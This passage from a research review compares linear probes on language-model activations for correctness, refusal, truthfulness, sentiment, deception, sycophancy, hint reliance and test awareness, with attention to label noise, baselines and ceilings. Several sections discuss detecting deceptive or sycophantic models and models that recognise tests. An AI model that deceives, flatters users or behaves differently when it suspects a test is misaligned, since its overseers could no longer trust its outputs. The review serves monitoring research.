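Take a test where the model has an 80% chance on half the questions and a 30% chance on the rest. The best forecast is success on the first half and failure on the second, which gives

(0.80 + 0.70)/2 = 75%

accuracy. Always forecasting success gives 55%.

The AUROC has a similar limit. About 73% of the right answers come from the easier questions, and about 78% of the wrong answers come from the harder ones. A random right answer therefore comes from an easier question than a random wrong one in 0.73 × 0.78 ≈ 57% of pairs. Both come from the same half in another 37% of pairs, which count as ties, so the AUROC is

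0.57 + 0.37/2 ≈ 0.75

A probe with 70% accuracy on this test would have a chance-corrected score of only 0.33. But with the true ceiling, it covers

(70 − 55)/(75 − 55) = 0.75

of the distance from always forecasting success to the best possible forecast.

If a model's success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, a probe could reach at most 75% accuracy and an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83. Correctness probes score close to that on familiar questions, but they may still be well below their ceiling, because the ceiling is close to 1 when a model gets most questions either nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

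The best possible accuracy also depends on how researchers collect answers. Suppose they label each question by whether at least three of five answers are right. An 80% chance of a right answer then becomes a 94% chance of a "right" label, a 30% chance becomes 16%, and the best possible accuracy in the example rises from 75% to 89%. If the model always picks its most probable token, it gives the same answer every time, so every pᵢ is 0 or 1 and sampling doesn't limit accuracy.

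Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that their forecasts were usually better for answers generated without random sampling because the labels for those answers contain less noise. Their averages over three mathematics datasets only weakly support this. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the AUROC was 0.84 without sampling and 0.76 for a vote, but the corresponding scores were 0.79 and 0.80 in the 7B version and 0.68 and 0.85 in the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B. One of the three datasets has only 30 problems, so chance could account for much of this variation.

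### Two kinds of difficulty in the same activations

Comparing properties within one model removes some of these complications. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes for human difficulty and for the model's own success rate use the same activations and problems. The table sets their Spearman correlations beside those for word counts:

| Model | Human difficulty, words | Human difficulty, probe | Model's success, words | Model's success, probe |
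|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

In every row, the probe scores higher on human difficulty than on the model's own success, but its lead over word counts is larger for success (0.15 to 0.19) than for human difficulty (0.09 to 0.15).

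With a ceiling of 1 for both, the probe would still cover a larger share of the distance for human difficulty (35% to 54%) than for success rates (20% to 32%). But the success rates are noisier than the human ratings, which come from large numbers of students. Lugoloobi and colleagues used only five answers per problem to estimate the success rates for GPT-OSS-20B, so an estimate of a true rate of 0.5 would typically be off by about 0.22. For the Qwen models they used 50 answers, which reduces the error to about 0.07. For GPT-OSS-20B with high effort, lowering the ceiling for the success rates to about 0.68 would make the two shares equal.

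### Refusal and correctness in small models

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared several targets in Qwen3-1.7B, using 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. The questions cover well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the model's training data ends. The model answered 235 correctly, got 402 wrong and declined to answer 147, typically with "As of my knowledge cutoff". These refusals are about missing knowledge, not safety.

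The linear probes use the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. Kazei compared them with four baselines that use only the question's words, simple features such as its length and year, its subject, and the category assigned by its author. The table shows the best baseline for each target:

| Target | Always naming the commoner class | Best baseline | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
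| Whether the question concerns later events | 62.2% | 95.2% | 98.2% | +3.0 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, later events only | 62.6% | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 |
| Correct answer | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Correct answer, earlier facts only | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Correct answer, obscure facts only | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |

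The refusal probe has a balanced accuracy of 0.874 and an AUROC of 0.944, so its performance doesn't depend on wrong answers being more common than refusals. Its advantage over the baselines is also clearer than the correctness probe's, where a difference of two or three points could come from choosing the best of 29 layers. The ceiling from random sampling can't explain this result, because the model always chose its most probable token.

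However, the ranking depends on which grader labels the answers. The original grader was Qwen3-1.7B itself, and a stricter grader with web search agreed with it on 87% of the answers. With the original labels, the probes beat word counts by 7.7 points for refusal and 6.0 for correctness. With the stricter labels, they beat word counts by 3.9 points for refusal and 9.8 for correctness.

It also depends on the model. On the same questions, the refusal probe's lead over the best baseline is 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B but only 2.2 in Llama 3.2 3B. Kazei also tested Llama on balanced samples from TriviaQA and from PopQA, a set of questions about more and less famous subjects. These are the average leads over the best prompt baseline:

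| Target in Llama 3.2 3B | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +24.9 | +21.3 |
| Correct answer, refusals excluded | +20.8 | +17.7 |
| Refusal | +18.4 | +25.4 |

The first row counts refusals as incorrect, and Llama declined to answer 63% of the PopQA questions. The second row excludes refusals, and most of the lead remains. Llama's correctness probe also transfers well between the three datasets, keeping 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common class. In Qwen and Gemma, the corresponding probes do worse than that baseline on average when tested on a dataset they weren't trained on.

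Size doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3-4B gains only 5.8 points on PopQA. Kazei suggests that the cause is a stage of Llama's training that taught the model to decline questions it had confidently answered wrongly. These experiments can't separate the effect of that stage from other differences between the model families. The baselines are also fairly simple, so another model's activations might reproduce part of Llama's lead, as they did for several models in Ashuach and colleagues' tests.

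### Three behaviours in one pipeline

Bajwa and Poesio trained probes for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These are the highest AUROCs among the five probes they tried for each behaviour:

| Behaviour | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | 0.992 (AI Liar), 0.706 (role-play) |
| High stakes | 0.996 | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | 0.976 | 0.879 |

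Sycophancy has the lowest score on familiar data, but on new data it scores higher than high stakes and higher than deception on one of its two tests. The scores on the two deception tests differ by more than the scores for any two of the three behaviours do on familiar data. In AI Liar, which has only 54 examples, the honest and deceptive replies are identical and only the situation in the system prompt differs, which resembles the training data. In the role-play test, the situation is the same and the reply differs.

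Bajwa and Poesio's smaller model, which they suggest as the reason their scores fall short of earlier ones, can't fully explain the gap for high stakes. Their best attention-based probe scores 0.755 on a set of real conversations, compared with about 0.96 for the earlier probe on a 70B model. But in the earlier work, the same probe design averaged 0.887 on an 8B model and 0.916 on a 70B one, a difference of only 0.03.

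The sycophancy score also needs a baseline of its own. All the sycophantic replies agree with the user, but so do 29% of the non-sycophantic training replies, because in those cases the user was right. A detector that responds only to agreement would score

0.71 + 0.29/2 ≈ 0.86

on data with these proportions. The probe's 0.976 on familiar data is well above this. If the new arithmetic examples have similar proportions, its 0.879 there is barely better than detecting agreement. Bajwa and Poesio didn't test whether the probe can distinguish sycophantic from sincere agreement.

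### The scores side by side

The table collects results for the main properties. "New data" means a change of dataset, subject or situation, so the change is harder in some rows than in others. A dash marks a figure missing from the table, though someone may have measured it.

| Property | Study | Source of labels | Metric | Familiar data | New data | Text baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
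| Truth, short statements | Marks and Tegmark | Known facts | Accuracy | – | 97% | 49% on new data |
| Truth, TruthfulQA | Liu, Chen and colleagues | Answer key | Accuracy | 82% | 54% | – |
| Deception | Bajwa and Poesio | Instructions or scenarios | AUROC | 1.000 | 0.706–0.992 | – |
| False answers by personas | von Klinski and colleagues | Known facts | AUROC | – | 0.862 | 1.000 from the system prompt |
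| The same, with a shared prompt | von Klinski and colleagues | Known facts | AUROC | – | 0.438 | – |
| Harmful requests | Llorente-Saguer | Source dataset | AUROC | 0.992 | 0.96 | – |
| Harmful requests | Wang, Wei and colleagues | Source dataset | Accuracy | 98% or more | 0–31% on HarmBench | 84–100% on familiar data |
| Refusal, mostly for safety | *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* | Judged responses | Accuracy | 89% | – | – |
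| Refusal for lack of knowledge | Kazei | Judged responses | Accuracy | 89% | – | 82% |
| Sentiment, long reviews | Di Palma and colleagues | Review ratings | Accuracy | 93% | – | 92% |
| Sentiment, short reviews | Di Palma and colleagues | Review ratings | Accuracy | 92% | – | 79% |
| Correctness, trivia | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Marked answers | AUROC | 0.78 | 0.56–0.84 | 0.86; 0.45–0.68 on new data |
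| Correctness, mathematics | Lugoloobi and colleagues | Marked answers | AUROC | 0.845 | 0.720 | 0.761 |
| Reasoning towards a hinted answer | Angdembay and colleagues | Runs with and without a hint | AUROC | 0.75–0.84 | 0.48–0.62 | 0.63–0.75 |
| Reliance on a hint and two other tasks | Hong and colleagues | Effects of changing the input | Accuracy | 83–91% | – | About 90–94% for the hint task, estimated |
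| Whether a prompt comes from a test | Nguyen and colleagues | Source of the prompt | AUROC | – | 0.64–0.83 | 0.60 |
| Whether the model takes it for a test | Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues | A sign the model learned to write | AUROC | – | 0.66 | – |

The two groups overlap when probes are compared with their text baselines. With a ceiling of 1, the probe closes about 0.1 of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling for long reviews and 0.6 for short ones, compared with 0.35 for correctness in mathematics and about 0.3 for reasoning towards a hinted answer. These shares mix accuracy with AUROC, and the last two would be larger with a realistic ceiling. Truth probes transferred from numbers to Spanish reach 0.94, well above the rest, but they were tested on short, unambiguous statements, and no property of a model's own reasoning in the table has an equally clean test.

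Even a single study may score different methods by different rules. Aiersilan applied a fixed threshold of 0.5 to the truth probes, but gave the competing methods the threshold that maximised the sum of their accuracies on the two classes. This favoured the competing methods, so the probes' lead in accuracy is, if anything, larger than reported.

Probes in both groups can also fail on new data. Negation lowered the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's truth classifiers by roughly 20%, according to *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025). The paper also cites work on reasoning tasks, where probes for a model's uncertainty worked on similar datasets but failed when the type of reasoning changed.

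## Why properties of a model's own reasoning may be encoded differently

Probes may score lower on properties of a model's own reasoning because models encode these properties in a form that is harder to decode, or because the labels are noisier and the text contains fewer words that give the answer away. The second explanation has the best support so far. There is weaker evidence that the correctness of a model's answer is easier to decode once the model has given it, and that no single direction in the model's activations captures correctness in every domain. The idea that training on text does little to make models represent their own processing is mostly conjecture. Nearly all the evidence is about correctness, and very little is about whether a model relies on hints or is aware that it is being tested.

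### Labels that depend on the model

A first-order label, such as whether "Bishkek is in Germany" is true, is a function of the text x alone:

y = f(x)

A meta-cognitive label also depends on the model M and on the random choices s it makes while sampling words:

y = g(x, M, s)

For correctness, g is 1 if the model's answer a(x, M, s) equals the true answer t(x), and 0 otherwise.

*LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) includes a multiple-choice question on 48213 × 87, where the right option is 4194531 and a wrong one is 4194831. If one model picks the right option and another picks the wrong one, the same text is labelled 1 for the first model and 0 for the second. On the 108,000 arithmetic questions in the training set, Ministral-3-8B gave the right option an average probability of 81%, and Llama-3.2-3B gave it 34%. If each model sampled one answer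 per question, their labels would differ on at least 47% of the questions.

For a single model that always picks its most probable answer, g is also a function of the text, so the difference in form does not by itself make correctness harder to decode. But the two functions differ in how a model could have learned them. A model can learn where Bishkek is from books and websites, but no text written before the model existed could have recorded which multiplications it would get wrong.

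Hong and colleagues label a model's reliance on a hint by comparing its probabilities with and without the hint. When the model processes the version with the hint, it does not have to compute what it would have answered without it. Its activations may still show how much it used the hint, but they do not necessarily contain the difference in probabilities that defines the label.

### What the explanations predict

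| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Training rewards representing content, but not the model's own processing | Probes improve after training that rewards self-assessment |
| The property is spread over many tokens and layers | Combining several reading points beats the best single one |
| The property exists only after the model has done the work | Scores rise after the answer by more than the answer's wording explains |
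| The property takes several directions or a non-linear readout | Probes transfer badly between tasks, or a small neural network beats a linear probe |
| The encoding is just as good, but labels are noisier and the text has fewer helpful words | The gap narrows with cleaner labels and fair baselines |

Each explanation also has to account for the difference between properties of a model's own reasoning and properties such as truthfulness. Truth probes, like correctness probes, often transfer badly, so poor transfer does not show that models encode correctness differently.

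### Before and after the answer

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared probes applied before and after five open-weight models answered questions about facts, logic and mathematics. Kale first asked each model to estimate its chance of answering correctly, then had it answer, then asked how likely the answer was to be right. The probes used the last token of each request for an estimate. The models always chose their most probable token, so random sampling added no noise to the labels.

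The average AUROC rose from 0.696 to 0.756 for facts, from 0.628 to 0.722 for logic and from 0.634 to 0.668 for mathematics. These modest gains are hard to attribute mainly to the extra computation between reading the question and giving the answer, because the gain was smallest in mathematics, where a model typically does the most of this computation.

Some of the gain may also come from the answer's wording, because the later probe can use the answer's length, its tone or a visible mistake. Kale reports no text baseline. In Qwen3-32B, the later probe's AUROC on logic questions peaked at 0.80 at layer 8 of 64 and fell to 0.74 by layer 32. Such an early peak is consistent with a probe that relies partly on wording. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) includes a suitable control, a baseline built from the words and lengths of both the question and the answer.

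Kale concludes that confidence is easiest to decode in intermediate layers, typically 16 to 24, where the probes are best calibrated. But the same layer number marks different stages of processing in different models, because layer 32 is the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B and only halfway through Qwen3-32B. The results also do not cover the second half of Qwen3-32B.

### Consistency and correctness

Correctness depends on both the model's answer and the facts. Yax and colleagues also measured something that depends only on the model, its output consistency, which is how concentrated its probabilities are on one option. If there are K options with probabilities pᵢ, then

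consistency = 1 + (Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)/log K

This is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when the model is certain of one. With four options, a confident error has the same consistency as a confident right answer:

| Probabilities | Probability of the right option | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the right option, 1% on each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |
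| 25% on each option | 0.25 | 0 |

Yax and colleagues trained ten models to predict, before answering, the probability they would give to the right option. A linear probe on the last layer made each prediction. They trained the probe together with small sets of extra weights inside the model, then tested the models on question categories that were not in the training data.

For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with their target, the probability of the right option, but 0.94 with consistency. On arithmetic, where the test questions were very similar to the training questions, the correlations were 0.99 with the target and 0.84 with consistency. A model trained on arithmetic also followed consistency more closely than correctness when tested on medicine or science.

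Yax and colleagues interpret this as two kinds of self-prediction. Consistency is a property of the model's current state, so it is available for any question. Predicting correctness seems to require a record of which kinds of question the model gets right, which an outside observer could also learn. But another model's activations might also predict consistency, because hard questions probably make most models' answers vary more.

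They then repeated the training with the probe at the middle layer. On medical questions, the predictions still correlated more strongly with consistency (0.88) than with correctness (0.76). On arithmetic, they no longer correlated more strongly with correctness (0.86) than with consistency (0.88). The consistency signal therefore does not come only from the output probabilities that the last layer produces.

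It is less clear that correctness forms only in later layers. A model with a probe at its middle layer has only half its layers in which to learn which kinds of questions it tends to answer correctly, even though Yax and colleagues kept the number of trained weights the same. The extra weights also changed the models, so these results show what can be extracted with training, which may differ from what a linear probe would find in a frozen model.

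Even so, the results suggest that a model's activations contain a fair amount of information about its own processing. The models' uncertainty seems fairly easy to predict. Confident errors are hard to detect because the model's uncertainty doesn't distinguish them from correct answers.

### One reading point or many

A probe at a single token can miss a property that depends on how activations change from token to token, and averaging over tokens does not always help. Suppose one coordinate takes the values +1, −1, +1 and −1 over four tokens in one reasoning trace, and stays at 0 in another. Both averages are 0, so a linear probe on the average cannot separate the traces, even though the coordinate changes by 2 between consecutive tokens in the first trace.

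Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, built a score from such changes. At each layer they measured the distance between the activations of neighbouring tokens,

‖hₜ − hₜ₋₁‖

and averaged it over the trace, giving more weight to the layers that changed the activation most. The score needs no labels or training. In reasoning models it tends to be higher when the final answer is right. Shorter traces also tend to be right, so token count is a natural baseline. These are the average AUROCs for five reasoning models:

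| Dataset | Change in activations | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Token count predicts correctness at least as well as the activation score on all three. In Qwen3-4B, the activation score still predicted correctness among MATH-500 traces of similar length, so it captures more than length. In the two models not trained for long reasoning, the score was close to chance on MATH-500, at 0.54 and 0.56.

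Furuya and Tanimura interpret the score as a sign of how much internal reasoning the model does, though they do not claim to have isolated a single causal mechanism. The score does not seem to measure correctness directly, because when they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on worked solutions to the test problems, the model's accuracy rose slightly while the score fell steadily.

They did not train a linear probe on the same traces, so the results do not show that a probe at one token would have missed anything. Zhang, Chen and colleagues probed single tokens in other reasoning models and reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.84 on mathematics, though their probes had the advantage of labelled examples. A linear probe can also combine activations from several points. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies a model that runs its layers four times, and joins activations from three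 layers on each pass into one vector of 24,576 numbers. To test whether information about correctness is unusually spread out, researchers would need to check whether such pooling helps probes for correctness more than probes for truth or sentiment.

### Linear and non-linear readouts

There is a simple reason why correctness might need a non-linear probe. Suppose a model answers a yes–no question, and its activation has one coordinate for the true answer, t, and one for the model's own answer, a, each +1 for yes and −1 for no. The model is right when t and a have the same sign. A linear probe computes

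s = w₁t + w₂a

| Case | t | a | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, yes | +1 | +1 | w₁ + w₂ |
| Right, no | −1 | −1 | −(w₁ + w₂) |
| Wrong, true answer yes | +1 | −1 | w₁ − w₂ |
| Wrong, true answer no | −1 | +1 | −(w₁ − w₂) |

If the four cases are equally common, every choice of weights gives an AUROC of 0.5. The product t·a separates right from wrong answers perfectly, and a small neural network could learn to compute it. A linear probe can succeed only if the model has already computed whether the two answers agree, or if something else, such as the difficulty of the question, predicts the label. The same problem arises when probing for whether an answer matches a hint.

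Kale compared linear probes with small neural networks at predicting correctness, using 600 training examples per domain. On factual questions, logistic regression applied before the answer had a calibration error of 0.156, compared with 0.354 for a network with one hidden layer. Logistic regression also did better in logic and mathematics, and when applied after the answer. Kale takes this as a sign that the information is largely encoded linearly.

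The comparison does not support such a strong conclusion, because it uses only calibration error. A classifier that always gives a probability of 0 or 1 has a calibration error equal to its error rate, so one that is 65% accurate has a calibration error of 0.35. The neural networks may have separated right from wrong answers about as well as logistic regression but been overconfident, as flexible models often are when they have few training examples.

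Zhang, Chen and colleagues provide more informative results. They used validation data to choose between linear and non-linear probes, and kept the linear version in 15 of 24 cases. So there is no good evidence that detecting correctness generally requires a non-linear probe, though one may help in particular cases.

The evidence for several directions is stronger. Kale found that predictors trained on activations from before the answer carried over between datasets of the same kind, but not reliably between facts, logic and mathematics. A direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia did little better than chance on school word problems. These failures could mean that models encode success separately for each kind of task, or that each probe learned which questions are hard within one kind of task.

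### What training rewards

Language models learn from text by adjusting their probabilities for the next word. If word i follows a passage with frequency pᵢ and the model gives it probability qᵢ, the average loss is

−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

which is lowest when every qᵢ equals pᵢ. Suppose one word follows 70% of the time and another 30%. Using natural logarithms, a model that gives the first word a probability of 0.70 has a loss of 0.61, while one that gives it 0.99 has a loss of 1.39. Training on text therefore does reward models for encoding one fact about themselves, namely how uncertain they should be about the next word.

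Training does not directly reward models for recording whether they relied on a hint or are about to make a confident error. This would explain why the predictions that Yax and colleagues studied followed consistency on unfamiliar topics, but their experiment did not test what the original training had rewarded.

Training can clearly improve what models report about themselves. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and separately asked whether they knew the answers. They then adjusted the models' weights to reward both correct answers and accurate claims of knowledge. Their measure is

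d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

where H is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model claims to know the answer, F is the same share for wrongly answered questions, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that the claims carry no information about correctness.

In Qwen2.5 3B, d′ rose from 0.29 to 1.02. Its reported rates imply that it originally claimed to know 23% of the answers it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, these shares were about 70% and 31%. All five open-weight models ended with a d′ of 0.89 to 1.02, and the improvement extended to other languages and to invented facts that the researchers had taught the models. (The training also raised Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy from 36% to 51%, so it changed more than the model's claims.)

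These results concern models' reports rather than their activations. In models without such training, Kale's probes ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the models' stated confidence did, by 0.05 to 0.15 AUROC. Although the probes had labelled examples that the models lacked, the result still shows that a poor report does not imply poor encoding. Running probes before and after Park and colleagues' training would help show whether the training added information to the activations or mainly improved the model's use of information already there.

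### Information a model can report

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied which parts of an activation a model can put into words. For each layer they estimated how a small change in the activation would affect the final layer at the same and later tokens, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

Combining J with the matrix that turns the final layer into token scores gives one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. The J-space is the set of points that can be reached by combining a few of these directions. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations.

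This small part has a large effect on what the model says. In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers split the representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space, which held 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. When they swapped the part inside the J-space for that of another concept, the new concept was among the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

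Models also use information that does not pass through the J-space. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space made the model name French as the language of a Spanish passage, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines at the right width while the J-space contained no sign of the character count. The count did appear there when the prompt asked for it.

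The results suggest that activations may contain information in a form that the model does not use for reporting, which would be one reason a probe can do better than the model's own report. They also suggest that the prompt can change what information a probe can read. Kale's probes read activations just after the model was asked for a confidence estimate, and might do worse during ordinary answers.

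However, these experiments do not explain why probes score lower on meta-cognitive properties. A linear probe can use any part of the activation, inside or outside the J-space. Also, most of the concepts tested are first-order, such as sports, countries and languages.

Gurnee and colleagues do report some self-related content. The words "halfway" and "done" appeared in the J-space while a model counted to five, and "fake" and "fictional" appeared during some safety tests. The researchers also compared a model before and after its later training, and found that this training added traces of self-monitoring, such as "BUT" when they made the model begin a response that went against its preferences. This gives some support to the idea that training shapes self-related representations. These examples show what the method can find, but not how accurately it detects a given state. Donnelly, Chapple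 and colleagues used a similar method to predict whether their model judged prompts to be tests, and it did only moderately well.

### Better labels for the same activations

Kale also tried to recover the benefit of waiting for the answer without actually waiting. The probe trained after the answer gave each training example a probability of being correct. Kale then trained a second linear predictor to estimate that probability from the activation before the answer. At test time, this distilled predictor used the same activations as the ordinary early probe. It differed mainly in its training targets, which were probabilities instead of right-or-wrong labels. These are the average AUROCs:

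| Questions | Early probe | Distilled predictor | Probe after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

Based on these averages, the distilled predictor closes 58% of the gap between the other two probes for facts, 72% for logic and 53% for mathematics. Kale reports 66%, 59% and 32%, perhaps because he calculated the share for each model before averaging. By either calculation, a good part of the apparent gain from answering was already available in the earlier activations, along a direction that the ordinary probe missed.

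Probabilities are likely better targets because a single right-or-wrong label contains little information. If a model gets 70% of a certain kind of question right, each label is still 1 or 0, so a probe needs many examples to learn the rate. A target close to 0.7 gives the rate directly. The two early predictors also used different kinds of regression, which may explain part of the difference.

With 25 training examples each, distilled predictors were better calibrated than ordinary early probes, and Kale therefore presents the method as needing few labels. But the probe that supplied the distilled predictors' targets was trained on the full training set, so they benefited indirectly from many more labels.

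These results fit the other evidence that noisy labels lower probe scores. Random sampling limits how high a correctness probe can score, and Angdembay and colleagues got a higher AUROC after removing doubtful examples, though differences in difficulty may explain part of that rise.

Better labels, however, cannot help a probe detect a model's confident errors if nothing in the model's activations distinguishes those errors from correct answers. Detecting them then requires information from another source, such as a second model that is more accurate on the subject.
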